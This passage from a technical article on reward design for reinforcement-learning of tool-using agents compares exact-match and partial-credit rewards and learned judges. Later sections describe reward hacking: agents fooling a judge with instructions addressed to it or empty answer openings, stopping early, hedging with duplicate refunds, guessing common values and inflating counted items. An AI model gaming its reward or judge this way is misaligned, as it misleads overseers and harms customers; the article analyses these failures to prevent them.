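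Each half of this check catches errors the other misses. The replay can reveal a hidden setting that blocks a later step, while the image comparison can reveal a wrong window that happens not to interfere. In cases where only one of the two checks passed and human judges agreed with each other, the image comparison matched the human verdict 61.2% of the time and the replay 38.8%. Requiring both to pass matched it 81.2% of the time. The combined check rejects every such case by definition, so the judges also considered most of them failures.

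The threshold has to be strict. On disputed cases, image comparison alone agreed with people 56.9% of the time at a threshold of 0.99, but only 33.9% at 0.95 and 26.6% at 0.91. These figures understate its accuracy on ordinary cases. In the same study, people sided with the combined check in 54% of the 50 cases where it disagreed with GPT-5.4 as a judge, which is hardly distinguishable from a tie with so few cases.

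For the lamp order, a developer could run the shop's shipping and payment software on the agent's final state and on the target, then compare the parcel labels and refunds. This would catch C's wrong refund method. It would miss D's altered phone number, because replay tests only the parts of the state that later actions depend on, and the software for this order never uses the other customer's record.

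### Verifiers that inspect the environment

A judge that reads a transcript or looks at screenshots can't check a setting that doesn't appear in them. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAGEN, in which the verifier is an agent with its own tools. It starts with the task, the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent being judged did. If these aren't enough, it opens earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it runs commands, reads files or clicks through the application. It then returns success or failure, with a confidence level.

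The table compares VAGEN with other judges on 361 desktop tasks, using human verdicts as the reference. All the judges use the same underlying model. Precision is the share of rollouts passed by a judge that actually succeeded.

| What the judge uses | Accuracy, stronger agent | Accuracy, weaker agent | Precision, weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot (DigiRL) | 73.8% | 79.8% | 68.4% |
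| Last 15 screenshots (ZeroGUI) | 83.7% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Last 15 screenshots and the agent's text (FullTrajEval) | 84.7% | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| Mainly probes of the environment (ProRe) | 87.3% | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| Screenshots, then probes if needed (VAGEN) | 92.9% | 93.4% | 88.5% |

Accuracy can be misleading when most rollouts fail. The weaker agent solved 22.4% of the tasks according to the benchmark's test scripts, so a judge that always answered "failed" would agree with the scripts 77.6% of the time. The judge that saw only the last screenshot agreed with them 72.9% of the time.

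Training on better verdicts also produced a better agent. Cui and colleagues trained the weaker agent with GRPO on about 6,000 synthetic tasks, with each judge in turn providing the reward. The agent's success rate rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe, the next best.

VAGEN takes many steps to check a rollout. It averaged 17.4 steps on the stronger agent's rollouts, which themselves averaged 28.5. Without the tools for interacting with the environment, it needed only 6.4 steps, but its agreement with the test scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. A verifier can also change what it inspects, so developers should either take the snapshot for any exact comparison before running the verifier or give the verifier read-only access. Because VAGEN works from the task description rather than a verified target, it can misread the task in the same way as the agent.

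### Predicting the remaining work

All the scores above measure how similar two states are. A model could instead take the agent's state and the target and predict how many more calls are needed, or the probability of reaching the target. In a shop that locks modified orders, such a model could learn that B can no longer reach the target, even with two fields right, while A still can.

The training data would come from continuing rollouts from saved states and recording what happens. Bang and colleagues ran a similar experiment for a different purpose, returning 83 failed rollouts to various earlier points and letting the agent continue up to five times from each. Continuing from partway through led to success more often than starting over, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. The share of continuations that succeed estimates how promising a state is, and a model could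 learn to predict that share without running the continuations each time.

*BoostAPR* (2026) uses a related method for code repair, although it scores finished patches instead of remaining work. It generates four patches per problem, runs them, and trains a reward model on the results. The training score combines whether the patch applies, the share of tests it passes and a penalty for large edits. A second reward model assigns credit to individual lines. Both models are based on measured outcomes, whereas text similarity depends on how one developer happened to write the fix.

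If the model is calibrated, about 30% of continuations should succeed from states where it predicts a 30% chance of success. But its predictions apply only to the agent that produced the data, and they become outdated as that agent improves. They are also least reliable for unusual states, and training will push the agent toward any of these that the model rates too highly. If the prediction is used as a potential, with exact match as the actual reward, a wrong prediction can slow learning but doesn't change which behaviour is best.

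### When an agent learns to satisfy the judge

A judge that rarely errs on ordinary rollouts may still err consistently on a particular kind of text, and reinforcement learning tends to find that text. Suppose all eight rollouts in a GRPO group fail, but the judge passes one because it contains a certain phrase. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the group's only real success. The phrase becomes more common, and soon the judge's average error rate on ordinary rollouts no longer applies to the ones it grades.

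Such text might be the opening of a good answer with nothing after it, an instruction addressed to the judge, or a field filled with so much complicated material that the judge overlooks the error. An agent can produce any of these without understanding that there is a judge.

Text can lower a judge's accuracy even when nobody wrote it to mislead. Cui and colleagues found that adding the agent's text and action history to the screenshots made verdicts slightly worse for the weaker agent, which they attribute to false claims in the agent's reasoning. VAGEN therefore removes the agent's plans and keeps only a summary of what it observed and did. Without this step, agreement with the test scripts on the weaker agent's rollouts fell from 85.0% to 82.8%.

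Developers can limit exploitation in four ways:

- **Restrict the input.** The judge should see only the field it has to grade, clearly marked as material to assess, and a program should first reject fields that are empty, too long or full of code.
- **Train on the exploits.** Empty openings, instructions to the judge and other known tricks can go into the judge's training data, labelled as failures. This protects against similar tricks but not necessarily new ones.
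- **Use a second check.** A different judge, or a person, can review a sample of the highest-scoring rollouts. If the training score rises while the second check stays flat, the agent is probably exploiting the first judge.
- **Take several verdicts.** Cui and colleagues found that a majority vote over repeated verifications improved accuracy. Voting removes random errors, but a phrase that fools the judge every time will win every vote.

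### Combining exact checks with a learned score

A program can check most of a database record exactly, including the address, product and refund, so only the note needs a learned score. This gives the agent much less room to exploit that score. If the reward combines the exact checks and the learned score correctly, nothing the agent writes in the note can make up for a wrong refund.

Song and colleagues evaluate their agents with a weighted sum. If a task has both code checks and a language model's grade, the code checks have a weight of 0.7 and the grade has a weight of 0.3. If it has only code checks, they determine the whole score. The alternative is to treat the note as one more required item, which passes if its grade reaches a threshold. The table compares the two methods for the lamp order, with a threshold of 0.7.

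| Rollout | Required fields right | Grade for the note | Weighted sum | All fields right and note passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, excellent note | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 |
| E, good note | 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |
| E, equally good note | 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1 |
| E, note says "refund not approved" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, a well-written note raises C's score from 0.56 to 0.85, even though C sent the money to the wrong place. The sum also keeps the accidental difference between 0.80 and 0.82, which GRPO can magnify into a large advantage. The threshold removes that difference. A developer who wants partial credit can still grade the structured fields one by one and add a fixed amount if the note passes.

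The developer should set the threshold using notes that people have already labelled as acceptable or not. If a false note does more harm than a clumsy one, the developer can set the threshold high and accept that some good notes will fail. Grades close to the threshold remain noisy, so repeated verdicts are most useful there. Human labels also have limits, since pairs of judges in the study by Bang and colleagues agreed on whether a screen had been restored in only 82% of cases. When two people disagree, no judge can match both.

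## Experiments that compare exact match with partial credit

An agent trained with exact match learns nothing until it completes a task, while partial credit can reward it for stopping short. Finding out which problem is worse requires experiments that change only the reward. The T1 and LOGIGEN experiments don't do this. A few recent studies come closer, but their results conflict. Partial credit produced a better agent after a single update in one study, but in another it could teach a model only the easier half of its task.

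### One update on retail tasks

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison closest to the lamp order. It used Qwen3-14B on the τ²-bench retail tasks that a program can check entirely from the database. For each of five random seeds, the untrained model attempted eight tasks six times each. For each seed, the team then trained a separate copy of the model with each reward, using the same 48 attempts.

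The exact-match reward was 1 for a successful task and 0 otherwise. The field-wise reward measured progress on the database fields that the task had to change, and a coarser version reduced this score to 0, 0.5 or 1. Two more versions kept the field-wise score but concentrated the credit on a few turns, one on turns that moved the database toward the target and the other on turns picked at random.

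They tested each copy on 19 other tasks, with four attempts per task. Their main measure, assertion support, takes the existing fields that had to change and gives the share that ended with the right value. It is a form of recall, so side effects don't lower it.

| Reward used for the update | Assertion support | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.522 | – |
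| Exact match | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Field-wise | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Field-wise, three levels | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Field-wise, credit only on turns that made progress | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Field-wise, credit on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 | −0.016 |

Field-wise credit beat exact match by 0.079 on assertion support, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.149, and was ahead on four of the five seeds. Assertion support resembles the field-wise reward, so it could favour the model trained on that reward. But field-wise training also produced a higher rate of full task success, which exact match rewards directly. The rate was 36.7% for the untrained model, 40.3% after field-wise training and about 35.1% after exact-match training. With 400 test attempts per reward, the 5.2-percentage-point gap between the two trained models amounts to about 21 attempts.

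Field-wise credit probably helped because more groups contained rollouts with different scores, which gave training a signal. Scores differed within 90% of the groups under the field-wise rewards, compared with 65% under exact match. The version with three levels kept 96% of the lead over exact match, so most of the benefit came from scoring some failed rollouts higher than others, and a finer scale added little.

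This doesn't explain why exact match left the model worse than no training. A zero-variance group has no effect on the update, so more of them should only slow improvement. The team capped the size of the gradient, which may explain the harm. Every version reached the cap, so the exact-match update moved the model about as far as the others, although it drew on about five informative tasks instead of seven.

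The decline could also be chance. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of their trained models, the scores changed by −0.042 to +0.159, which is as large as the difference between the rewards. Their main results therefore compare only models tested in the same batch. This removes disturbances that affect the whole batch, but not random variation between individual attempts.

The experiment also stops after one update. From the second update on, each model would collect its own rollouts, and the comparison would mix the effect of the reward with the effect of different data. The result therefore applies to the first step of training and doesn't establish which reward produces the better agent after hundreds of steps.

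The lead also depended on the model. With 8 billion parameters, field-wise credit was ahead by 0.048, on all three seeds. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no difference between the rewards. It completed the necessary sequence of tool calls in only 24% of its rollouts, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Field-wise credit can't help an agent that hardly ever gets a required field right. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 2% of its attempts, and almost none of its groups had any variance.

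### Why credit for the final write alone does worse

Giving credit to the turns that improved the database, instead of to the whole rollout, erased the gain, although it sounds more precise. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the steps that the database doesn't record. A successful retail rollout takes about five to eight tool calls, in which the agent looks up the customer, the order and the replacement product before changing the order. In 98% of rollouts, all the measurable progress fell on a single turn.

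The lookups change nothing in the database, so they get no credit, but the agent can't do without them. In every successful rollout, the order and product numbers in the final call came from earlier lookups. The paper calls the visible share of the necessary calls the verifier information density,

V_d = k / C,

where k is the number of calls whose success the checker can see and C is the number that success requires. With one visible call out of five to eight, V_d lies between 0.12 and 0.20.

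The version with random turns tests whether the harm came from crediting the wrong turns. If it did, moving the credit to random turns should have lowered the score. On the four seeds with both versions, crediting random turns scored 0.513 and crediting the turns with progress scored 0.499, a difference well within chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from leaving most of the necessary calls without credit, regardless of which turns receive it.

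GRPO normally gives every turn the full advantage, while concentrated credit gives it only once, so the total is eight times smaller in a rollout with eight turns. A second experiment controlled for this difference by distributing the same total in different ways. It used ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama-based model specialized in tool calls, on the BFCL benchmark with 20 seeds.

| Where the credit goes | Success rate compared with spreading it over all turns |
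|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 points |
| About three turns where the checker saw a change | −1.7 points |
| About three random turns | −0.3 points |
| All tool calls | +1.0 points |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than chance. The explanation accounts less well for the small loss with random turns, because three turns still leave part of the sequence without credit. Perhaps the loss is small because random turns vary from rollout to rollout and together cover more of the sequence. Giving every turn the full advantage, as GRPO normally does, added another 3.3 points over spreading a fixed total.

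In a simulated task, concentrating credit on particular steps helped only when the checker could verify about 80% of the necessary steps, so applying the score to the whole rollout is the better default for developers who score database states. LOGIGEN's turn-by-turn adjustment mostly avoids this problem because every turn keeps the ordinary advantage, and the adjustment lowers it only for steps backward.

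### How a half-right result can hold up learning

Partial credit can also slow an agent down. Shang and colleagues prove this for a model that chooses among a fixed set of outputs for one task. Each output has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes it more likely. Training changes the number for output y at the rate

π(y) × A(y),

where π(y) is the output's current probability and A(y) is its advantage over the average score.

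Suppose the shop's agent does nothing (A) in 49% of its attempts, sends the refund to the wrong place (C) in 50%, and completes the order (E) in 1%. The average score is 0.41 under partial credit and 0.01 under exact match.

| Rollout | Probability | Partial credit | Push, π × A | Exact match | Push, π × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0 | −0.201 | 0 | −0.005 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.195 | 0 | −0.005 |
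| E | 0.01 | 1 | +0.006 | 1 | +0.010 |

E has the highest score under partial credit, but the push toward C is 33 times stronger because C is much more common. As C spreads, it takes probability from both E and A. In this simplified model, by the time C makes up about 99% of attempts, E has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%, and the push toward E is only about a fourteenth of its initial strength. The agent will eventually move on to E, but very slowly. Exact match increases only E's probability from the beginning.

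The theorem generalizes this by comparing training on the true score with training on an altered score that gives the mediocre output the lowest value. For any time T, if the best output is rare enough at the start, training on the true score takes at least T longer to get close to the maximum. If p is the best output's initial probability, the time grows at least in proportion to p^(−14/13) with the true score and at most in proportion to p^(−1) with the altered one.

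The delay can be arbitrarily long, but the ratio between these two bounds grows slowly. Making the best output a million times rarer raises the ratio by a factor of only 2.9. The actual ratio may be larger, since the proof gives only a lower bound for the slower case.

The proof assumes exact gradients, which account for every possible output, even one that the agent would produce once in a million attempts. In practice, a trainer has to sample a success before exact match can reinforce it, so the theorem leaves out the main weakness of exact match.

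The theorem also treats the outputs as unrelated, but C and E share four of their five fields, so an agent that learns to produce C has learned most of what E requires. Shang and colleagues also find that if the best and mediocre outputs have enough in common, and the model meets further conditions, credit for the mediocre output need not slow learning. Giving the mediocre output the lowest score can then stop the model from ever reaching the best one, because every push away from the mediocre output also pushes the model away from the best.

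### Two constraints in one answer

To test the idea on language models, Shang and colleagues took ordinary prompts and added two formal constraints, such as "the response must start with a verb", using the same two for every prompt in a dataset. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 16 prompts per step and 96 answers per prompt. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each constraint an answer met, and exact match gave 1 only for meeting both.

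When the untrained model met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. When one constraint was noticeably easier, a model trained with partial credit could learn only that one, while a model trained with exact match could learn both. Results were similar for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

Any harm from partial credit must happen early in training, before every answer meets the easy constraint. After that, partial credit gives only scores of 0.5 and 1. GRPO turns these into the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so partial credit and exact match train the model identically. The model can still end up worse with partial credit if, by then, it has almost stopped producing answers that meet the harder constraint.

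However, exact match was unreliable. In the setting where it could teach both constraints, the model learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently, because small variations in the computation determined whether the model produced enough full successes. The developer therefore had to choose between a reward that taught one constraint and exact match, which had about an even chance of teaching both or neither.

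The large groups also made exact match look better than it would in most agent training, because few developers can afford 96 long conversations with a simulated customer for every task. If 0.1% of answers meet both constraints, a group of 96 has a 9% chance of containing one, compared with 0.8% for a group of eight.

As a counterexample, the paper also reports that partial credit quickly taught both constraints in some pairs where one started out much easier. Exact match sometimes failed on these pairs, especially if the model almost never met both constraints at the start. Unequal difficulty therefore doesn't determine which reward will work. The team chose pairs that illustrate typical behaviours, so the experiments show that each outcome occurs but not how often.

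### Word overlap in search agents

Three studies compare exact match with token F1 for agents that search for information and answer questions. They score the text of an answer rather than the state of a database, so their partial credit rewards shared words instead of correct fields. They are still useful here because they run for many more updates than the retail experiment.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO to search Wikipedia, using questions that require several linked facts. They changed only the reward, comparing exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor that gave 0.1 to wrong but correctly formatted answers. They ran each reward with three different seeds.

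The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, averaged over seven benchmarks with 51,713 questions in total. The untrained model scored 9.2%. Because the three seeds ran for different lengths, the first column uses only the part of training that all of them completed. The last column covers the four benchmarks whose questions require several facts to answer.

| Reward | Exact answers, first 180 steps | Exact answers, full runs of 180 to 312 steps | Attempts without a usable answer |
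|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1% | 29.4% | 22.8% |
| Token F1 | 30.5% | 31.8% | 12.7% |
| Token F1 with floor | 30.7% | 31.5% | 5.0% |

Over the first 180 steps, the exact-match reward came last on all three seeds, even though the test was also scored by exact match. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of coming last on all three seeds, and the chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 11%. Each score also comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions themselves, which inflates the scores. Jayadas and colleagues consider only one seed's gap, 6.9 points, to be clearly larger than this inflation.

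When they finished, the agents trained on exact match were at least as accurate as the others. Among completed attempts with two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for token F1 and 34.1% for token F1 with the floor. But they more often ran out of turns or text before answering. Exact match gives 0 to both a wrong answer and no answer, so an agent gains little by finishing unless its answer is likely to be right. Token F1 gives partial credit for an answer with a few correct words, and the floor directly rewards finishing.

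Jayadas and colleagues suspect that zero-variance groups made the exact-match reward less effective, but they didn't record the variance. Their other numbers make this plausible. Early in training, about 4.5% of answers matched exactly, and each group had only five rollouts. If every question were equally hard, 79% of the groups would have contained only failures. The true share was probably higher, since questions differ in difficulty. Larger groups might have helped as much as changing the reward.

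In a larger model, the difference nearly disappeared. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to decide when to search or run code. Replacing exact match with token F1 changed the average over five benchmarks from 48.0 to 48.2. The change raised scores on two sets of factual questions, by 1.2 and 1.8 points, but lowered them on arithmetic and financial tables.

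The losses come from numeric answers. An answer of "15 million dollars" shares two of three words with "50 million dollars", so token F1 gives it partial credit even though it is wrong. Field-wise credit avoids this if each value must match exactly.

The training method may also have narrowed the gap. Kumar and colleagues use a critic instead of comparing rollouts within a group. A failed rollout still provides a training signal if the critic expected it to succeed, so training with exact match doesn't require groups that contain both successes and failures.

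*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found the opposite of the small-agent study. Plain token F1 did worse than exact match because the agent learned to avoid answering. With added penalties for not searching and for not answering, token F1 did better than exact match. Why the agent stopped answering in this study but not in the others is unknown. Jayadas and colleagues used token F1 without these penalties and saw no collapse. They also point to R1-Searcher, an earlier 7-billion-parameter system, for which token F1 beat exact match in a single run. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement.

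### Which conditions favour which reward

Much of the disagreement makes sense once the starting conditions are taken into account, although few experiments have varied any of them separately.

| Condition | Reward it should favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent almost never succeeds fully but gets some fields right | Partial credit | Consistent with several studies, but none varies the success rate alone |
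| One field is much harder than the rest, and the agent sometimes succeeds fully | Exact match | Tested with pairs of constraints, with results in both directions |
| Getting one field right helps the agent get the others right | Partial credit | Analysed in a simplified model, not isolated in language models |
| Training continues for a long time | Unclear | One long run in the study of small search agents |

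**Initial chance of success.** The value of partial credit depends on how many full successes the trainer samples, which depends on both the group size and the success rate. *SWE-RL* is an extreme case because its model almost never reproduced a developer's patch. In the retail experiment, however, partial credit made no difference for models that rarely completed the necessary calls. Partial credit is thus most useful when the agent often gets part of a task right but seldom all of it.

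**Unequal difficulty.** Suppose the shop's agent gets the refund method right 2% of the time and each of the other four fields 95% of the time, all independently. It then gets all five fields right in 1.6% of orders. With groups of eight, exact match gives a signal in 12% of groups and partial credit in 83%. But the refund method accounts for only 9% of the variance in the partial-credit score, so the agent mostly learns to avoid occasional errors in fields it already usually gets right.

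Partial credit can still succeed here if the agent keeps trying different refund methods while it improves the other fields, but it fails if the agent settles on the credit card. A developer can detect this by tracking each field's success rate during training, not just the average score, which may keep rising while the agent gets the refund method wrong more often. Switching to exact match once the other four fields are always right changes nothing under GRPO, so the developer has to act earlier, by changing the reward, raising the refund method's weight or adding gift-card orders.

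Shared skills could explain why partial credit worked well on the retail tasks but sometimes failed with formal constraints on a text. In the lamp order, the agent needs the order number for all three changes, so learning to look it up for the address also helps with the lamp and the refund. Two formal constraints may have nothing in common. However, the two experiments also differ in model, group size and length of training. A direct test would compare tasks whose fields are equally hard but depend on shared lookups to different degrees.

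**Length of training.** The retail experiment covers only one update. Partial credit has an immediate advantage there because it gives a signal in more groups, while a tendency to settle on half-right results would take longer to appear. In the longest run of the small search agents, exact match improved from 24.9% at step 180 to 31.8% at step 310, overtaking token F1 with the floor (30.9%) but not plain token F1 (35.2%). This result comes from a single seed, so exact match may start slowly, or this run may have been lucky.

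None of these studies compares the two rewards by training agents on final database states for hundreds of updates with everything else held fixed. Such an experiment could start from several checkpoints of the same agent, with full success rates such as 0.1%, 2% and 20%, and use the same tasks and number of rollouts for each reward. It would need to report full success and side effects as well as the success rate of each field. Otherwise, an agent that stopped improving after learning four of five fields could look like one that is still improving.

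## How agents exploit partial credit, and what prevents it

An agent that leaves the lamp order four-fifths finished may not have learned the last step yet, or it may have settled on the behaviour that earns the highest average score. The second case is Goodhart behaviour, and further training only makes it more common. Each form of it comes from a particular weakness in the scoring formula. Some forms have appeared in trained agents, while others are predicted from the formula's arithmetic.

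| Behaviour | Weakness in the score | Evidence from trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting credit for fields that were already right | Unchanged fields count as successes | Predicted only |
| Doing the easy fields and stopping | Continuing puts earned credit at risk | Seen in web agents, cause uncertain |
| Making many changes | Only recall counts | Seen in web agents, cause uncertain |
| Writing common values without reading the case | Each field earns credit separately | Predicted, with one similar case in a web agent |
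| Adding checkable items | The score is an absolute count | Documented in a video game, predicted for databases |
| Copying the recorded end state | The check covers only the result | Documented in a simulated robot, predicted for databases |

Misleading a learned judge is a separate problem, because it depends on the judge's errors and not on how the score adds up fields.

### Credit for fields that were already right

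When half of a task's checks cover records that must stay the same, rollout A scores 0.5 for doing nothing. Under GRPO, this credit cancels out as long as every rollout keeps it. It becomes a problem when the developer compares scores with a fixed threshold. For example, if the developer uses every rollout that scores at least 0.5 for imitation training, the model learns to copy A.

Giving credit only for checks that fail on the initial state prevents an agent from earning points for doing nothing. But the checks that already pass then no longer affect the score, so an agent can damage protected records without losing points. The developer has to add those checks back, either as a penalty or as a condition for receiving any credit.

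### When stopping earns more than continuing

Suppose the agent has four of five fields right, as in C, for a score of 0.8. To correct the refund method, it has to cancel the refund and issue a new one. This works 30% of the time. Otherwise both the amount and the method end up wrong, for a score of 0.6. Attempting the correction therefore earns an average of

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72,

so partial credit favours stopping. This differs from stalling on half-right outputs, where the better behaviour earns more but is too rare to spread. Here, even an agent with unlimited practice at a 30% success rate would learn to stop.

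More generally, let s be the current score, p the probability that the attempt succeeds and f the score after a failed attempt. Under partial credit, attempting wins if

p + (1 − p) f > s.

If a failed attempt scores the same as stopping, attempting is always the better choice. Partial credit therefore rewards stopping only when continuing can lower the score, for example by damaging a finished field, incurring a penalty for extra turns or running out of time.

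A completion bonus changes the balance. If partial credit has weight c and the bonus has weight 1 − c, stopping earns 0.8c and attempting earns 0.72c + 0.3(1 − c). Attempting wins when c is below 0.3/0.38, or about 0.79. The general limit is

c < p / (s − (1 − p) f).

| Probability of success p | Average partial credit for attempting | Attempting wins if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
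| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GRPO makes the limit on c stricter. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight stop and four attempt the correction. In 24% of such groups, all four attempts fail and no rollout gets the bonus. The scores then differ only slightly, at 0.8c for stopping and 0.6c for attempting, but GRPO scales them to advantages of +1 and −1. Averaged over all possible outcomes, attempting has the higher advantage only if c is below about 0.53. At c = 0.5, the average scores are 0.51 for attempting and 0.40 for stopping, but the average advantages differ by only 0.02. A developer who sets c from the expected scores alone can therefore end up with an agent that stops instead of attempting the correction.

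The bonus also encourages the agent to attempt the correction, even though 70% of attempts leave the customer worse off. If an employee could finish the order, the shop may prefer an agent that stops and reports what is missing. The reward then needs to score stopping with an honest report higher than stopping silently.

### Web agents that answer early

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) trains an agent to collect several facts from different pages of a website and return them in one structured answer. The reward is

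R = R_correct + 0.3 R_format + 0.5 R_process,

where R_correct gives partial credit for agreement with the verified answer, R_format checks the structure and R_process rewards productive use of tools. Each term can reach 1, so an answer with nothing right can score 0.8 out of 1.8.

The study trained an existing agent, WebExplorer-8B, with GRPO for 200 steps on three mixtures of human-checked and synthetic tasks. The table compares the untrained agent with the best of the three trained versions on 150 new tasks. An answer counts as early and partial if the agent gave it before using half of its 16 rounds and it contained less than 60% of the required facts.

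| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a final answer | 50.7% | 96.0% |
| Tasks with a fully correct answer | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| F1 over individual facts | 0.249 | 0.453 |
| Early partial answers, as a share of tasks not fully solved | 14% | 39% |

Training nearly eliminated missing answers, but most of the additional answers were wrong or incomplete. In one task, the agent had to list animated series from the Angry Birds franchise. It stopped after five rounds with two of the seven expected items, yet earned 1.58 of 1.8 points. R_correct was 0.78, probably because the formula compares each expected item with the most similar item in the answer and gives credit for shared words. In another task, the agent stopped after six rounds with nothing right and received 0.8, more than it would have received for no answer.

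The rise from 14% to 39% overstates the change in behaviour because those figures include runs that gave no answer, which can't count as early answers. Among answers that were not fully correct, 16 of 43 (37%) were early and partial before training, compared with 39 of 94 (41%) after. With a longer context, the share rose more clearly, from 38% to 50%. Training also limited rollouts to eight rounds, so an agent that stopped after seven in the test may have been keeping to the length it had practised. The study didn't train a version on exact match, so it doesn't establish that partial credit caused the early stopping.

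The paper proposes lowering the weights of format and process to at most 0.1 each, and giving credit for process only when at least part of the answer is right. A completely wrong answer would then score at most 0.1. According to the paper, which doesn't test this change, the reward would become sparser. In its logs, exact match scored only 6.5% of 1,456 training samples above zero, while a model grading partial correctness scored 35% of a different set of 80 above zero.

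*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 already trained models on 46 long terminal tasks, with partial credit for subtasks. Of 660 unresolved runs, 79% ran out of time and 19% ended because the agent stopped by itself. In 14 of these early exits, the agent had a score of at least 0.75. The scores were used only for evaluation and had no influence on the models, so these results don't show that partial credit caused the exits. Seven of the 14 exits were by different models on the same task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. This points more to a requirement the models overlooked than to a habit of stopping early.

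### Teams in which only one agent gets out

A completion bonus can't help if the agents almost never complete the task. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, studied teams of agents (not language models) in a small grid world with laser beams. An agent can safely stand in a beam of its own colour to block it and let a teammate pass. Each agent that reaches an exit earns 1 point, and the team earns another if everyone exits. Each death in a beam subtracts 1 point, and blocking a beam earns nothing by itself.

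A logic solver sorted the layouts into those that two agents can win without helping each other and those that they can't. The researchers then trained two-agent teams with five algorithms and tested the teams on 500 unseen layouts of each kind. The table shows the results after training on 500 layouts, averaged over the five algorithms.

| Layouts | Nobody exits | One agent exits | Both exit |
|---|---|---|---|
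| Winnable without cooperation | 8.2% | 21.6% | 70.2% |
| Cooperation required | 41.4% | 58.5% | 0.1% |

The reward was the same in both rows, so partial credit alone did not prevent joint success. Joint success was rare where one agent's progress depended on another's unrewarded help. With the algorithm that had the highest exit rate, exactly one agent escaped in 86.7% of episodes and both did in 0.2%. Across the algorithms, in 90.4% of the episodes with one exit, the other agent survived to the end but never crossed the beam. In a larger experiment with three agents, teams succeeded fully in 332 of 15.75 million test episodes.

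One explanation is the stopping calculation. A certain exit earns 1 point, and a joint exit earns 3. If a failed attempt to cooperate leaves both agents inside, cooperation is worth attempting only when it works more than a third of the time, and these teams succeeded far less often. But Molinghen and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the effects of training time, exploration and credit assignment. They also didn't train teams on joint success alone, which might have taught them nothing. Joint exits were so rare that the researchers had to tune the algorithms' settings on the exit rate instead.

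For a task like this, making completion reachable is probably more useful than raising the bonus. For example, training could start from states in which a teammate already blocks the beam, though preparing and checking those states takes work.

### Making many changes when only recall counts

If only the required changes affect the score, an agent that is unsure can hedge. Suppose a shop stores each refund as a new row, and the agent can't tell whether the customer wants the refund on a gift card or a credit card. It can pick one or issue both, since the extra refund won't lower its score.

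| Behaviour | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one method, right half the time | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Issue both refunds | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Recall favours issuing both refunds, even though the customer then gets $30 instead of $15, whereas F1 favours issuing only one, because the second refund adds two unrequested changes.

The trained web agents show a similar pattern. Their reward is based on the best match for each expected item and, as the paper describes it, deducts nothing for extra items in a list. Their answers contained 51–53% of the expected facts, but only 41–44% of the facts they gave were right. This is consistent with a reward that doesn't penalize extra items, but telling whether the reward caused it would require comparison with a model trained on F1.

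F1, a separate penalty for side effects, and a gate all reduce what an agent gains by hedging. With each, the developer must decide which extra changes are harmless, because otherwise a useful log entry lowers the score as much as a second refund.

### Writing common values without reading the case

Suppose every order in the training set ends with the status "modified", and 90% of refunds go to a credit card. An agent that writes these two values without reading the request scores (1 + 0.9)/5 = 0.38 on average. Looking up the customer's preferred refund method would raise this by only 0.02. If the reward also deducts 0.03 for each extra tool call, the agent scores higher by skipping the lookup, even though it then sends one refund in ten to the wrong payment method.

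The claim that agents exploit partial credit on database tasks is a prediction. In the closest case from the web-agent study, the agent had to find the submission deadlines for eight tracks of a conference. It found several different dates but wrote "October 21, 2001" for all eight. Three were right, so partial credit gave the answer an F1 of 0.53. Since the agent had already found the other dates, this was more likely a mistake in writing the answer than a learned shortcut.

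A developer can train the agent on equal numbers of gift-card and credit-card orders. Guessing the payment method is then right only half the time, and looking it up adds 0.1 to the average score instead of 0.02. This training set doesn't match the shop's real mix of orders, so the developer needs a separate evaluation set that does.

Li and colleagues take a related approach with files and programs. The checks that agents can see carry little weight and cover only file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values or added noise, so an agent can't do well by writing fixed outputs. Each task needs a generator for the hidden cases and a reference solution that passes all of them.

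### Adding items when the score counts them

An absolute count can reward an agent for creating more things to count. Suppose an agent in the shop gets a point for every refund row with the right order number and method. If it splits a $15 refund into three $5 refunds, it gets three points instead of one. An early trained agent did something similar in a boat-racing game, driving in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

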